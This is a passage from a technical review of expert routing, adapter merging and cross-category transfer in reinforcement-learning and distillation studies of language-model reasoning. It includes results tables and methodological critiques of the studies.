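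The system scored 53.48 on the 11 datasets and beat T0-3B on eight. But this score also comes from a search on the test data. The researchers tried 13 ready-made embedding models. Only two led to scores above T0-3B's 51.43, and most of the others led to scores between 43 and 48. The researchers also tried ten ways of formatting the text before embedding it, and only the best one beat T0-3B. On the writing tasks, retrieval scored 32.61, 5.37 points below T0-3B.

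Retrieval worked much better on new questions from the 36 training datasets, where it averaged 57.70, compared with 47.30 for T0-3B and 50.00 for T0-11B. It found an expert trained on the right dataset for 280 of the 296 prompts. Adding eight new experts to the library did not change the average, whereas a multi-task model normally needs more training on old tasks when it learns new ones.

When Muqeeth and colleagues tested retrieval with their own experts, it scored 50.0 on the 11 datasets, below T0-3B's 51.6. They then tried a finer way of combining experts. After training each adapter, they froze it and trained a gate for another 100 steps. The gate is a vector that learns which inputs its adapter is useful for. When the system answers a question, each layer compares every token with all the gates and uses the two best-matching adapters, so a single answer can draw on many experts.

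This system, PHATGOOSE, scored 56.9 on the 11 datasets. Even without the three sentence-completion datasets, it led T0-3B by 51.2 to 47.6. On CB, an inference test, it scored 71.7, compared with 59.9 for the best single expert on that dataset. PHATGOOSE rarely used that expert, which suggests that combining skills helped more than finding the right specialist. But on BIG-bench Hard it only tied with T0-3B at 34.9. Expanding the library from 36 to 166 experts raised that score to 35.6 but lowered the score on the lighter BIG-bench selection from 37.3 to 35.2.

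### Merging experts into one model

Merging avoids the choice by combining the parameters of several specialists into one model. Jang and colleagues subtract the base model's parameters from each specialist's and add a weighted sum of the differences back to the base:

θ_new = θ_base + Σ λ_i (θ_i − θ_base).

Setting every λ_i to 1/N gives a plain average of N specialists. Averaging the adapters for Cosmos QA and Social IQA gave a score of 51.99, below both originals (54.63 and 52.77). A merge of two fully fine-tuned models scored 53.68, slightly above the better of the two (53.48), but a gain of 0.20 is too small to show that merging combined their abilities.

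The team also merged a summarising model with a translation model to produce summaries in another language. The merged model beat a multilingual version of T0 on four of five languages, with an average ROUGE-L score of 12.43 against 9.71. Both averages are low (a perfect match scores 100), so neither model did the combined task well.

Muqeeth and colleagues averaged all 36 of their experts and scored 45.4 on the 11 datasets, the worst result of any method they tried. The same average scored 35.3 on BIG-bench Hard, slightly above T0-3B's 34.9.

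### Routing and merging in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies support routing for tasks that have their own specialist. *Semantic Adapter Routing with Fine-Tuning Task Embeddings* (2026) describes a method that picks among adapters for 23 tasks and achieves 97.4% of the performance of always using the right adapter.

In *Dynamic Expert Specialization*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a mixture-of-experts model on six domains, including mathematics, code and law. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The team recorded which experts the router used for each domain and updated mainly those. The resulting model averaged 51.6 on eight tests, compared with 51.0 for separate models each trained on one domain and 46.6 for one model trained on all the domains in the usual way. On seven general benchmarks outside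 those domains, it scored 62.4, the same as before tuning, while the single-domain models averaged 58.8.

In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) trained specialists in mathematics, code, tool use and safety from a 7-billion-parameter model, then joined them with a small router. The joined model averaged 49.1 over seven categories, up from 31.3 for the starting model. Retraining one model on all the new data gave an average of 47.8, or 50.5 when the team also repeated an earlier stage of training on text from those domains. But the joined model's gains came from the four categories that had a specialist. Reasoning, which had none, rose only from 29.8 to 30.8, and chat fell from 48.9 to 38.7. The two retrained models also improved little on reasoning, scoring 31.3 and 31.8.

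Plain averaging did much worse in the same experiment, scoring 36.9, and only 6.5 when the specialists had also trained on large amounts of domain text and had drifted further apart. In *MergeBench* (2025), a test of eight merging methods, merged models still did worse than multi-task models on the specialists' own domains.

The evidence is least encouraging for new tasks. Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, collected 958 adapters that users had shared online for Llama 3.1 8B and tried to reuse them on 62 tasks. They used 100 labelled examples of each task to adjust the weights of the merged adapters. Their merging method raised average accuracy from 46.7% to 65.2%, but training one new adapter on the same 100 examples gave 65.7%. Merging the new adapter with 30 existing ones gave 67.5%. Replacing those 30 with random numbers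 gave 67.2%, so the shared adapters contributed almost no knowledge. Merging helped more when the library contained adapters for closely related tasks, and the benefit disappeared as the researchers removed the most relevant ones.

Combining reasoning steps is harder still. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Pause Recycling LoRAs and Prioritize Mechanisms to Uncover Limits and Effectiveness*, trained one adapter on who is married to whom and another on where people live, then combined them and asked where a person's spouse lives. Across six models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, the combined adapters answered fewer than 9% of these questions correctly. The researchers argue that each adapter learns to change the answer to one kind of prompt. A two-step question partly resembles both kinds, so the combination blends two answers instead of using one to find the other. Accuracy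 rose to between 73.5% and 95.1% when both adapters had also trained on worked two-step examples about other people, but the task was then no longer really new.

The same team trained adapters on two easier versions of a set of mathematics problems and tested them on a harder one. Without adapters, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model solved 68% of the harder problems. Averaging the adapters cut this to 34%, and routing between them cut it to 27%. Part of the drop may come from the solution format, since the model normally solves problems with Python code and the adapters were trained on solutions in plain prose.

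Another approach uses specialists as teachers. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Omni trained specialists in separate domains and then transferred their abilities to one general model. To test what else gets transferred, Tu and colleagues trained specialists on chemistry, physics and multilingual questions, then trained new models on the specialists' written reasoning. Across 27 paired evaluations, the new models' results ranked in nearly the same order as their teachers' (rank correlation 0.957). Specialists that stayed closer to the original model kept more of its general ability, and so did the models that learned from them.

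## Reinforcement learning on one reasoning category at a time

Most of the specialists described so far learned from answers that someone had already written. Since 2025, several teams have instead trained one model per reasoning category by reinforcement learning and tested each model on all the categories. Most of them use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares a group of attempts at the same problem. For an attempt with reward r, usually 1 or 0, the algorithm computes

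A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

and makes attempts with a positive A more probable and the others less probable. If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one gets 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, A is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with a 40% chance per attempt produces at least one correct answer in eight on 98% of problems, but a model with a 2% chance does so on only 15%. GRPO therefore works best where the model already succeeds some of the time.

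### Four categories and four specialists

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 problems from one category at a time. The maths test is MATH500, and the science test is GPQA, which has graduate-level multiple-choice questions. The logic test uses puzzles about speakers who either always lie or always tell the truth, and the puzzle test covers 36 other puzzle types. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the end of training. The bottom row shows the scores after the first training step, averaged over the four runs.

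| Trained on | Maths | Science | Logic | Puzzle | Mean of all four | Mean of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 66.3 | 19.6 | 30.3 | 5.9 | 30.5 | 18.6 |
| Science | 62.6 | 36.9 | 25.9 | 3.9 | 32.3 | 30.8 |
| Logic | 60.6 | 21.5 | 97.7 | 6.2 | 46.5 | 29.4 |
| Puzzle | 58.4 | 29.2 | 32.9 | 29.0 | 37.4 | 40.2 |
| First step | 39.8 | 9.8 | 21.2 | 2.2 | 18.2 | – |

Every specialist has the best score in its own category. The lead is 65 points in logic and 23 in puzzles, but only 3.7 in maths, which is less than the 5.4-point spread between the runs' first-step maths scores. None of the 12 off-category scores fell below its starting point.

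The logic specialist has the best overall mean, 46.5, mostly because it scores 97.7 on its own category. The puzzle specialist has the best off-category mean, 40.2, although this comparison favours it because its mean leaves out the hardest test. It also has the largest average gain on the three tests outside its category, 16.5 points, compared with 13.7 for the logic specialist, 8.9 for the science specialist and 7.3 for the maths specialist.

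A specialist's gain outside its category depended largely on the test. The next table compares the matched specialist's gain on each test with the average gain of the other three specialists.

| Test | Matched specialist's gain | Other specialists' average gain | Share of the matched gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 25.7 | 21.1 | 82% |
| Science | 27.3 | 13.6 | 50% |
| Logic | 76.6 | 8.5 | 11% |
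| Puzzle | 26.7 | 3.2 | 12% |

Almost any training improved maths, but logic and puzzles needed training on their own data to improve. The science gains may come partly from learning the answer format. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, yet the runs started at about 10%, probably because the model failed to give a readable answer to many questions. The maths and logic specialists still scored below 25% at the end, so their gains are weak evidence that they became better at science.

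### Training order and mixed training

Yang and colleagues also trained models on several categories, in sequence or all together. In the tables for these experiments, the same four specialists have different scores on their own tests: 82.8 instead of 66.3 in maths, 38.3 instead of 36.9 in science, 88.1 instead of 97.7 in logic and 20.2 instead of 29.0 in puzzles. The researchers don't explain the difference. The earlier scores, such as 66.3 in maths, come from curves logged during training, and the later ones probably come from a separate test afterwards. All the maths scores in the later tables are multiples of 0.04, as they would be if each model had answered the 500 questions five times.

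The logged 66.3 can't come from a single pass through 500 questions, because that would require 331.5 correct answers. It may be a point on a smoothed curve. Smoothing lags behind a rising score, so it could make the maths score too low but not the logic score too high. A separate test with different prompts or sampling settings could move scores in either direction. The length of training is also unclear, since the main text gives 15 passes through the data and the listed configuration gives six. Scores from one set shouldn't be compared with scores from the other.

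The next table uses the second set. Its first row gives each specialist's score on its own test and the score of the mixed model, which was trained on all three categories together.

| Training | Maths | Science | Logic | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist per category | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 | 69.7 |
| Mixed | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 | 71.9 |
| Logic, then maths, then science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 | 70.0 |
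| Maths, then logic, then science | 82.6 | 35.9 | 83.0 | 67.1 |
| Maths, then science, then logic | 82.8 | 38.0 | 75.9 | 65.6 |
| Logic, then science, then maths | 77.0 | 29.3 | 81.7 | 62.7 |
| Science, then logic, then maths | 78.0 | 30.4 | 76.2 | 61.5 |
| Science, then maths, then logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 | 56.3 |

The mixed model, which had three times as much training data as each specialist, beat the matched specialists in science and logic but trailed in maths by 2.3 points. Its win in logic depends on which set of scores is right, because the logic specialist's logged score of 97.7 is higher than the mixed model's 95.4. In a second mixture, with puzzles in place of logic, the mixed model averaged 47.7 and the specialists 47.1.

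Models that trained on maths before science did better in both subjects than models that trained in the opposite order. This held for all six orders in the table and for the six that included puzzles. In a run with only two categories, training on maths after science cut the science score from 38.3 to 25.4, about what guessing would give.

The later a model trained on logic, the lower its logic score. Forgetting alone would produce the opposite pattern, so training on other categories first seems to have made logic harder to learn. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning makes a model's attempts more alike, which leaves GRPO fewer differences to learn from, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

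### Six categories in Guru

Cheng and colleagues tested a wider range of categories with Guru, a dataset covering maths, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. Simulation problems ask the model to work out a program's output or input without running it. The team took 3,000 problems from each category and trained 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base models on each category separately and on all 18,000 problems together.

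Maths, code and science scores improved after training on other categories. Logic, simulation and table scores improved much less unless the model had trained on those categories, although the larger model showed some transfer to tables. The mixed model did about as well as the matched specialist on each test, and sometimes better.

The mixed model's training set included each specialist's problems and was six times larger. The experiment therefore shows that adding data from other categories did little harm, but not that a varied set of 3,000 problems would match a specialised set of 3,000.

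The way Cheng and colleagues chose which version of each model to report may also have favoured the mixed model. They tested every model on 13 tasks every ten training steps and kept the version with the best average across all 13. A logic specialist may have been better at logic at another point in training, so its logic score is probably too low. They also made this choice using results from the same benchmarks that appear in the matrix.

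The main chart can make small differences look large. Its colours run from the lowest to the highest score within each column, so a column with a two-point range looks as varied as one with a 40-point range. The researchers also published a chart of absolute gains, which shows the same split between the two groups of categories.

Cheng and colleagues then trained Guru-7B on the full dataset of 92,000 problems and compared it with published models that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning from the same base model. Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL focus on maths, and General Reasoner focuses on science and technical subjects. The table shows results for six of the 17 tests and the average across all 17.

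| Test | Guru-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | SimpleRL | General Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (maths) | 77.3 | 80.8 | 87.0 | 70.4 |
| HumanEval (code) | 82.6 | 67.4 | 58.1 | 61.1 |
| Zebra Puzzle (logic) | 39.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| HiTab (tables) | 74.2 | 54.1 | 50.4 | 54.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 35.8 | 32.7 | 36.7 | 39.6 |
| LiveBench (mixed) | 18.6 | 12.6 | 15.2 | 19.8 |
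| Average of 17 | 43.3 | 35.4 | 34.0 | 33.8 |

Both maths specialists beat Guru-7B on MATH500 but did much worse than it on code, logic and tables. IFEval and LiveBench lie outside Guru's six categories, and General Reasoner did better than Guru-7B on both. At 7 billion parameters, broad training raised the average mainly through categories that Guru had trained on. The 32-billion-parameter Guru beat the maths-focused models on both IFEval and LiveBench, but by only 0.2 points on IFEval. The models also had different training data and recipes, so breadth can't explain every difference in their scores.

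### Transfer between less familiar categories

Stojanovski and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each on one category of Reasoning Gym puzzles. The table shows each copy's accuracy on categories it had not trained on. The paper reports only some of these scores, and a dash marks each missing one.

| Test | Before training | Trained on algebra | Trained on algorithms | Trained on logic | Trained on games |
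|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8 | – | 52.9 | – | 45.6 |
| Algorithms | 13.5 | 20.7 | – | 16.4 | – |
| ARC (grid puzzles) | 6.5 | 4.2 | – | – | 4.3 |
| Arithmetic | 29.6 | 46.1 | 45.2 | – | – |
| Cognition | 11.6 | – | – | 24.9 | 24.7 |
| Games | 8.4 | 9.2 | – | 7.6 | – |
| Geometry | 0.8 | – | 23.2 | – | 6.8 |
| Graphs | 19.8 | – | – | 28.9 | 22.5 |

Training on algorithms raised algebra scores by 29.1 points and geometry scores by 22.3. Scores rose in 13 of the matrix's 16 filled cells and fell by 0.8 to 2.3 points in the other three. The matrix has no scores for specialists on their own categories, so it can't show whether they would have outperformed the other models there.

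In a separate experiment, Stojanovski and colleagues held out one task from the training category. Gains ranged from 2.0 to 11.7 points. The score on the held-out games task rose from zero to 3.3%, or about five correct answers in 150 attempts.

Some of the gains may come from learning to present answers properly. Training gave 1 point for a correct answer and up to 0.2 points for format, and Stojanovski and colleagues attribute part of the early rise in rewards to format. The test scores count only accuracy, but readable answers also help raise those scores.

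The starting model mattered too. Training on Reasoning Gym's algebra, arithmetic and geometry tasks raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 48.5 to 58.2 on MATH, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose only from 45.1 to 46.2. Both models gained 0.5 points on GSM8K, less than the standard error.

*Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer six-category matrix, with 1,000 problems per category. Training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, compared with only 5.0 for training on maths. Maths was among the categories that helped others least, as in the four-category matrix. Training on a uniform mixture of all six categories beat every single-category model on every test.

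The large gain on simulation from training on tables is hard to reconcile with Guru, where simulation improved little without simulation training data. The two studies used different models and amounts of training, which may explain the difference.

Even closely related tasks can affect each other unequally. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on six kinds of social interaction, one at a time. Two of them, Craigslist and Marketplace, involve negotiating a price. Training on Craigslist raised the Marketplace score from 0.174 to 0.491, while training on Marketplace raised the Craigslist score by less, from 0.318 to 0.502. The model trained on Marketplace scored 0.838 on that task, but the training barely changed the average score on the other five. Training on calendar scheduling lowered the average score on the other five by 0.060, with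 large drops on Craigslist and job interviews.

### Specialists that got worse elsewhere

Some specialist models trained by reinforcement learning lose ability outside their category. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 published models with the models they were trained from, using 16 benchmarks in maths, code and knowledge-intensive subjects such as law and medicine. On average, reinforcement learning raised scores by 2.87 points in the categories covered by the training data and lowered them by 3.19 points elsewhere.

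Results varied widely around those averages. Without two versions of a coding model called Absolute Zero Reasoner, the average gain in the models' own categories becomes a loss of 0.2 points. The 7-billion-parameter version gained 30.1 points in its own category and lost 23.3 elsewhere, while the 14-billion version gained 25.0 in its own category and 24.3 elsewhere. The 3-billion version lost 6.3 points in its own category and gained 2.6 elsewhere. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in their own categories.

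Published models differ in their training data, algorithms and starting points, so Hu and colleagues also trained three specialist models themselves, each starting from the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and using 40,000 problems in maths, code or knowledge. The maths and code specialists improved in their own categories but got worse overall on the other two, although the maths specialist did improve at code. The knowledge specialist got worse at knowledge questions but better at maths. No specialist made a statistically significant gain across the two categories it hadn't trained on.

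The choice of starting model may explain much of the disagreement with the four-category matrix and Guru. Those studies began with base models, which can improve simply by learning to answer questions. The DeepSeek model had already learned to write out its reasoning from a stronger model's traces, so reinforcement learning had less of this general improvement left to add.

When Hu and colleagues repeated the maths training with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the model gained 6.5 points in maths and 1.4 points in other categories, and both gains were statistically significant. The researchers emphasise that the gap between the change in maths and the change in other categories was about five points for both starting models, but the specialist built on the DeepSeek model lost 1.8 points in other categories.

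A low score before training can also distort the comparison. Fino1-8B, a finance specialist, fell from 3.26% to 1.28% on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions with the answers yes, no and maybe. Both scores are far below chance, which suggests that the grading program couldn't read most of the answers before or after training.

*Vero* reports larger losses. It divides its images and questions into six categories and trains a separate model on 100,000 examples from each, starting from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct in one series and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct in another. Training on any of the other five categories lowered scores for captions and instruction following by 15.8 to 35.5 points in the first series and by 6.9 to 13.9 in the second. Training on captions and instructions lowered scores in every other category in the first series. Some categories did help others. For example, training on spatial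 tasks raised science and maths scores by 3.5 points in the first series and 6.6 in the second.

A mixed model trained on 100,000 examples in total improved in every category, by 0.3 to 4.2 points in the first series and 1.9 to 5.2 in the second. Each specialist had the same amount of data, so training set size can't explain why the mixed model avoided the losses. This makes the Vero comparison better controlled than Guru's.

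The answer format caused part of the drop in captioning scores. A model trained on the other five categories, with rewards that only checked a marked final answer, fell from 64.8 to 26.8 on captions because it gave very short replies to everything. Changing the prompt and answer format brought the score back to 47.7, and adding captions and instruction following to the training data raised it to 70.6, above the starting score. The short replies resemble the class labels that the classifiers wrote when asked for summaries, but here reinforcement learning caused the narrow behaviour.

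The specialists also reasoned differently from one another. After training, the spatial specialist wrote an average of 1,983 words of reasoning per question, while the knowledge and recognition specialist wrote 76. The team also labelled short skills in the models' reasoning, such as comparing the ranges of a chart's axes. A simple classifier identified a skill's category with 77% accuracy.

In one Vero experiment, the researchers trained a model on a mixture that left out the knowledge and recognition category. Its score in that category still rose by 1.9 points, about the same as the 1.8-point gain of the model that had trained on it. But it gained less than that model on charts (6.4 points against 8.6) and on the average of all the benchmarks (4.9 against 5.8).

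### Pretraining as an explanation of transfer

Cheng et al. and Yang et al. suggest that transfer depends on how much of a category the model saw in pretraining. On this account, a model that has read a lot of maths already has the skills it needs, and reinforcement learning on almost any kind of problem makes it use them more reliably. Logic puzzles are rarer in pretraining text, so the model has to learn to solve them from logic data.

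Some of Guru's results fit this explanation. Cheng and colleagues measured Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, for models trained on the full dataset. On AIME, a hard maths competition, the 7-billion-parameter model beat its base model with few attempts, but the base model caught up at 64 attempts. Training seems to have made the model produce solutions it could already find more often, without adding many new ones. On Zebra Puzzle, which the researchers generated themselves, training raised the score even with many attempts. However, the 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME too, so the result also depends on model size.

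*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tests the idea more directly by controlling the pretraining data. When a type of context was almost absent from that data, reinforcement learning failed to generalise to it. When the context made up more than about 1% of the data, reinforcement learning generalised well, raising Pass@128 by up to 60%. This is good evidence that exposure can matter, but the experiment varied the contexts in which problems appeared rather than whole categories such as maths or logic.

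This explanation has less support for the Qwen models, because neither team measured how often each category appeared in the models' pretraining data. Both teams inferred from the subject matter that exposure was high, then used that inference to explain the transfer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of pretraining coverage from those of shared knowledge between categories or the training process.

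Difficulty is a competing explanation. In Guru, training on other categories helped with easier maths and code tests such as MATH500 and HumanEval, but much less with the harder AIME and LiveCodeBench, even though all four tests belong to categories that are common in pretraining. Tests with very low starting scores, such as ARC-AGI and program simulation, barely improved without training data from their own category.

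The difficulty of the training problems also matters. Cheng and colleagues trained one model on maths problems of mixed difficulty and another mainly on hard ones. The model trained mainly on hard problems scored higher on AIME (21.7 against 15.8) and MATH500 (78.6 against 75.8), but lower on HumanEval (73.1 against 82.3). Both models trained on maths, so exposure to a category in pretraining can't explain the difference on HumanEval.

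Earlier exposure to a category is also a poor predictor of losses in it. Vision-language models have usually seen many captions and instructions, yet the Vero specialists lost the most in that category. In the four-category study, maths training after science training lowered the science score by about a third.

The same training data can have opposite effects on different models. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that already follows instructions, on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tests one model gained where the other lost. The two models saw different data in pretraining, so exposure might still be the cause. The researchers instead propose that reinforcement learning changes how often a model uses each strategy it already has.

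Their simplified model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Let π₀ be the starting model's probability of choosing a strategy for a new problem. Let M be the set of strategies that can solve that problem, and S the set that training has favoured most on related problems. After training, the chance of choosing a workable strategy is

P = π₀(S ∩ M) / π₀(S).

Suppose a model tries exhaustive search half the time, algebra 30% of the time and guessing with checks 20% of the time, and that maths training rewards only search and algebra. On a new problem that only search can solve, the chance of choosing search rises from 0.5 to 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. On a problem that only guessing with checks can solve, the chance of choosing that strategy falls from 0.2 to zero. Training on one category can therefore help or harm performance on another without teaching the model any new strategy.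 The formula assumes a fixed list of strategies and training that runs to its limit, so both effects should be weaker in real models.

To look for such shifts, the team compared Qwen's answers before and after maths training on 240 questions, with 16 attempts per question. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in any of the starting model's 16 attempts at that question. The starting model may have used some of these strategies too rarely for them to appear in 16 attempts, so it is unclear whether training created new ones.

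A strategy that works in training can also fail on a harder version of the task. In a controlled experiment in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026), reinforcement learning taught a model valid reasoning that gave high training accuracy, but the reasoning changed and failed when the test problems changed. The starting model was capable of the task and did not cheat to earn its rewards. The paper proposes training at the same time on problems that ask for the one value of x that satisfies f(x) = y, which encourages the model to use reasoning that also works on harder problems.

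Measuring transfer during training avoids having to guess what a model saw in pretraining. Yang, Liu and colleagues do this by comparing gradients, the directions in which each category's problems push the model's parameters. If g_s is the gradient from training category s and g_t the gradient from another category t, then a small training step of size η on s changes the loss on t by approximately

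change in loss on t ≈ −η ⟨g_s, g_t⟩,

where ⟨g_s, g_t⟩ is large and positive when the two gradients point the same way. A step on tables should then help simulation if both push the parameters in similar directions. The team's method trains more often on categories whose gradients agree with the others and from which the model is still learning. Across 14 benchmarks, it beat three other ways of choosing training categories by 1.6 to 2.8 points on two small models. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers removed the measure of transfer.

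## Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces

Specialised models can also learn by imitating reasoning traces, as in the distillation experiments on GSM8K and MATH. The student model picks up the style of the teacher model that wrote the traces, and that style may not suit other kinds of problem. Four teams tested how far such training transfers and reached partly contradictory conclusions.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

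Cao and colleagues picked one symbolic task each for deduction, induction and abduction, so that knowledge of the world would not help. In the deduction task, the model finds true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. In the induction task, it continues a number sequence. For example, 5, 10, 6, 12, 15, 30, 26, 52, 55, 110 is followed by 106, because the steps repeat (double, subtract 4, double, add 3). In the abduction task, the model receives if-then rules and a goal, and works backwards to the values that would make the goal true.

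Two teacher models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-30B-Instruct, generated up to five reasoning traces for each of about 16,000 questions. The team trained two 8-billion-parameter student models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, on one task or on all three. They used four training methods: updating every parameter, training only an adapter (LoRA), inserting new layers, and "upcycling", which turns every other layer into a small mixture of experts.

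The table shows upcycled Qwen3-8B models that learned from the Qwen teacher. Each column is the percentage correct on 100 questions.

| Trained on | Deduction | Induction | Abduction | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 79.7 | 67.3 | 35.3 | 60.8 |
| Deduction | 92.0 | 73.0 | 34.7 | 66.6 |
| Induction | 89.0 | 77.0 | 11.0 | 59.0 |
| Abduction | 74.7 | 62.0 | 46.0 | 60.9 |
| All three | 87.0 | 69.0 | 51.0 | 69.0 |

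Every specialist improved on its own task by about 10 to 12 points. The mixed model has the best mean and beats the abduction specialist at abduction, but it trained on all the specialists' data together. With 100 questions, a score of 70 has a standard error of 4.6 points, so a five-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better.

Transfer was uneven. The induction specialist gained 9.3 points on deduction but lost 24.3 on abduction, and the abduction specialist got worse at both other tasks. Across both students, both teachers and all four methods, each kind of specialist has 32 scores on categories it was not trained on. Deduction training raised 19 of its 32 scores, induction training 15 and abduction training 12. Cao and colleagues call deduction a "universal donor", but that label seems too strong when 13 of its scores did not improve.

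The specialists didn't always beat the untrained model on their own task either. All 24 Llama specialists did, but when Qwen3-8B was trained on the Llama teacher's traces, only one specialist in 12 beat the untrained Qwen3-8B. The Llama teacher solved 33% of the deduction questions and 16% of the abduction ones, while Qwen3-8B solved 80% and 35% before any training. The team didn't remove traces with wrong answers, so Qwen3-8B was probably copying mistakes much of the time.

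Some runs may have failed. Three of the four mixed Llama students that learned from the Llama teacher scored zero on induction, while the fourth scored 56 and the untrained model scored 32.

### The same models on realistic tasks

Cao and colleagues also tested the models on five benchmarks in ordinary language, covering detective puzzles, everyday explanations, pronouns, logic questions and the truth of claims from Twitter and Wikipedia. The next table gives the average score across the five for whichever training method did best.

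| Student | Teacher | Untrained | Deduction | Induction | Abduction | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Llama | 68.42 | 70.14 | 69.49 | 69.34 | 69.04 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen | 68.42 | 70.97 | 70.55 | 67.23 | 68.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama | 55.41 | 58.70 | 57.58 | 56.79 | 56.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen | 55.41 | 54.79 | 56.13 | 59.19 | 58.53 |

The team reports that the mixture did worse than every specialist, and suggests that mixing dilutes what the model learns from each kind of reasoning. The reported result holds in the two rows with the Llama teacher. With the Qwen teacher, the mixture beat the abduction specialist in one row and the deduction and induction specialists in the other, where the deduction specialist came last.

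The margins are also too small to support a ranking. In the first row, the mixture trails the abduction specialist by 0.30 points and the deduction specialist by 1.10. The reported standard deviations for these four scores range from 0.1 to 0.7. Many other standard deviations in the same tables are exactly zero, so the reported values probably come from testing one trained model several times and omit the variation between training runs.

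Averaging the four training methods, instead of taking the best one, puts the mixture (64.8) ahead of the induction specialists (64.0) in that row and every group below the untrained model (68.4). Only nine of the 32 Qwen3-8B models that the team trained beat the untrained one.

Trained models scored from 19.8 to 79.3 on WinoWhy, the pronoun test, a range wide enough to shift a five-test mean by about 12 points. The largest gain on any single test, 14.60 points, was also on WinoWhy and came from abduction training.

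Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a single task represents each kind of reasoning, and the tasks differ in more than their logic. The training set had 8,800 abduction questions and 3,400 deduction questions, and the Qwen teacher's abduction traces were four times as long as its deduction traces. Satisfying a logical formula also involves trying values, checking them and going back, so the models may have benefited from learning to search rather than to deduce.

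One of the team's own examples shows how hard it is to tell whether a model is sticking to the premises. A logic question puts Barutin Cove on Snow Island, Snow Island in the South Shetland Islands and, oddly, Antarctica on the South Shetland Islands. The untrained Qwen3-8B relied on real geography and agreed that the cove is not in Antarctica. The deduction specialist disagreed, which the team counts as a success in sticking to the premises. But it reached that answer by reading the odd premise backwards, as if the islands were in Antarctica. The premises as written don't determine whether the cove is in Antarctica.

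### Maths specialists and the transferability index

Maths is the most common specialty among released reasoning models. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 such models with the models they came from. They sorted 12 benchmarks into maths, other reasoning (science, code, planning and medicine) and non-reasoning tasks such as following instructions.

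The models had improved at maths by very different amounts, so the researchers defined a transferability index. If B_g is the set of benchmarks in group g, and R(b) is a model's accuracy on benchmark b, the group's relative gain is

gain(g) = (1/|B_g|) Σ_b [ (R_tuned(b) − R_base(b)) / R_base(b) ],

and the index is

TI(g) = 100 × gain(g) / gain(maths).

A positive index means that scores in group g rose along with maths scores, and a negative one that they fell.

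Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison, training three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 maths problems. They trained one by reinforcement learning (GRPO) for 140 steps. They trained the other two to copy solutions from Qwen3-32B, one using its long thinking traces and the other using solutions it wrote with thinking mode off. They kept only solutions with correct answers and trained both supervised models for one and a half passes through the data.

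| Group | Test | Before training | Supervised, long traces | Supervised, no thinking | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| | AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| | MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| | OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| Other reasoning | GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| | LiveCodeBench (code) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
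| | ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| | HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| Non-reasoning | CoQA (conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| | MC-TACO (time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| | IFEval (instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| | HaluEval (false content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

The reinforcement learning model's relative gains on the four maths tests are 3.28, 3.09, 0.45 and 0.21, which average 1.759. Its gains on the non-reasoning tests are 1.82, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.14, which average 0.516. Its non-reasoning index is therefore 100 × 0.516 / 1.759 = 29.3. The index for the model trained on long traces is −41.2, and both supervised models had negative gains on all four non-reasoning tests.

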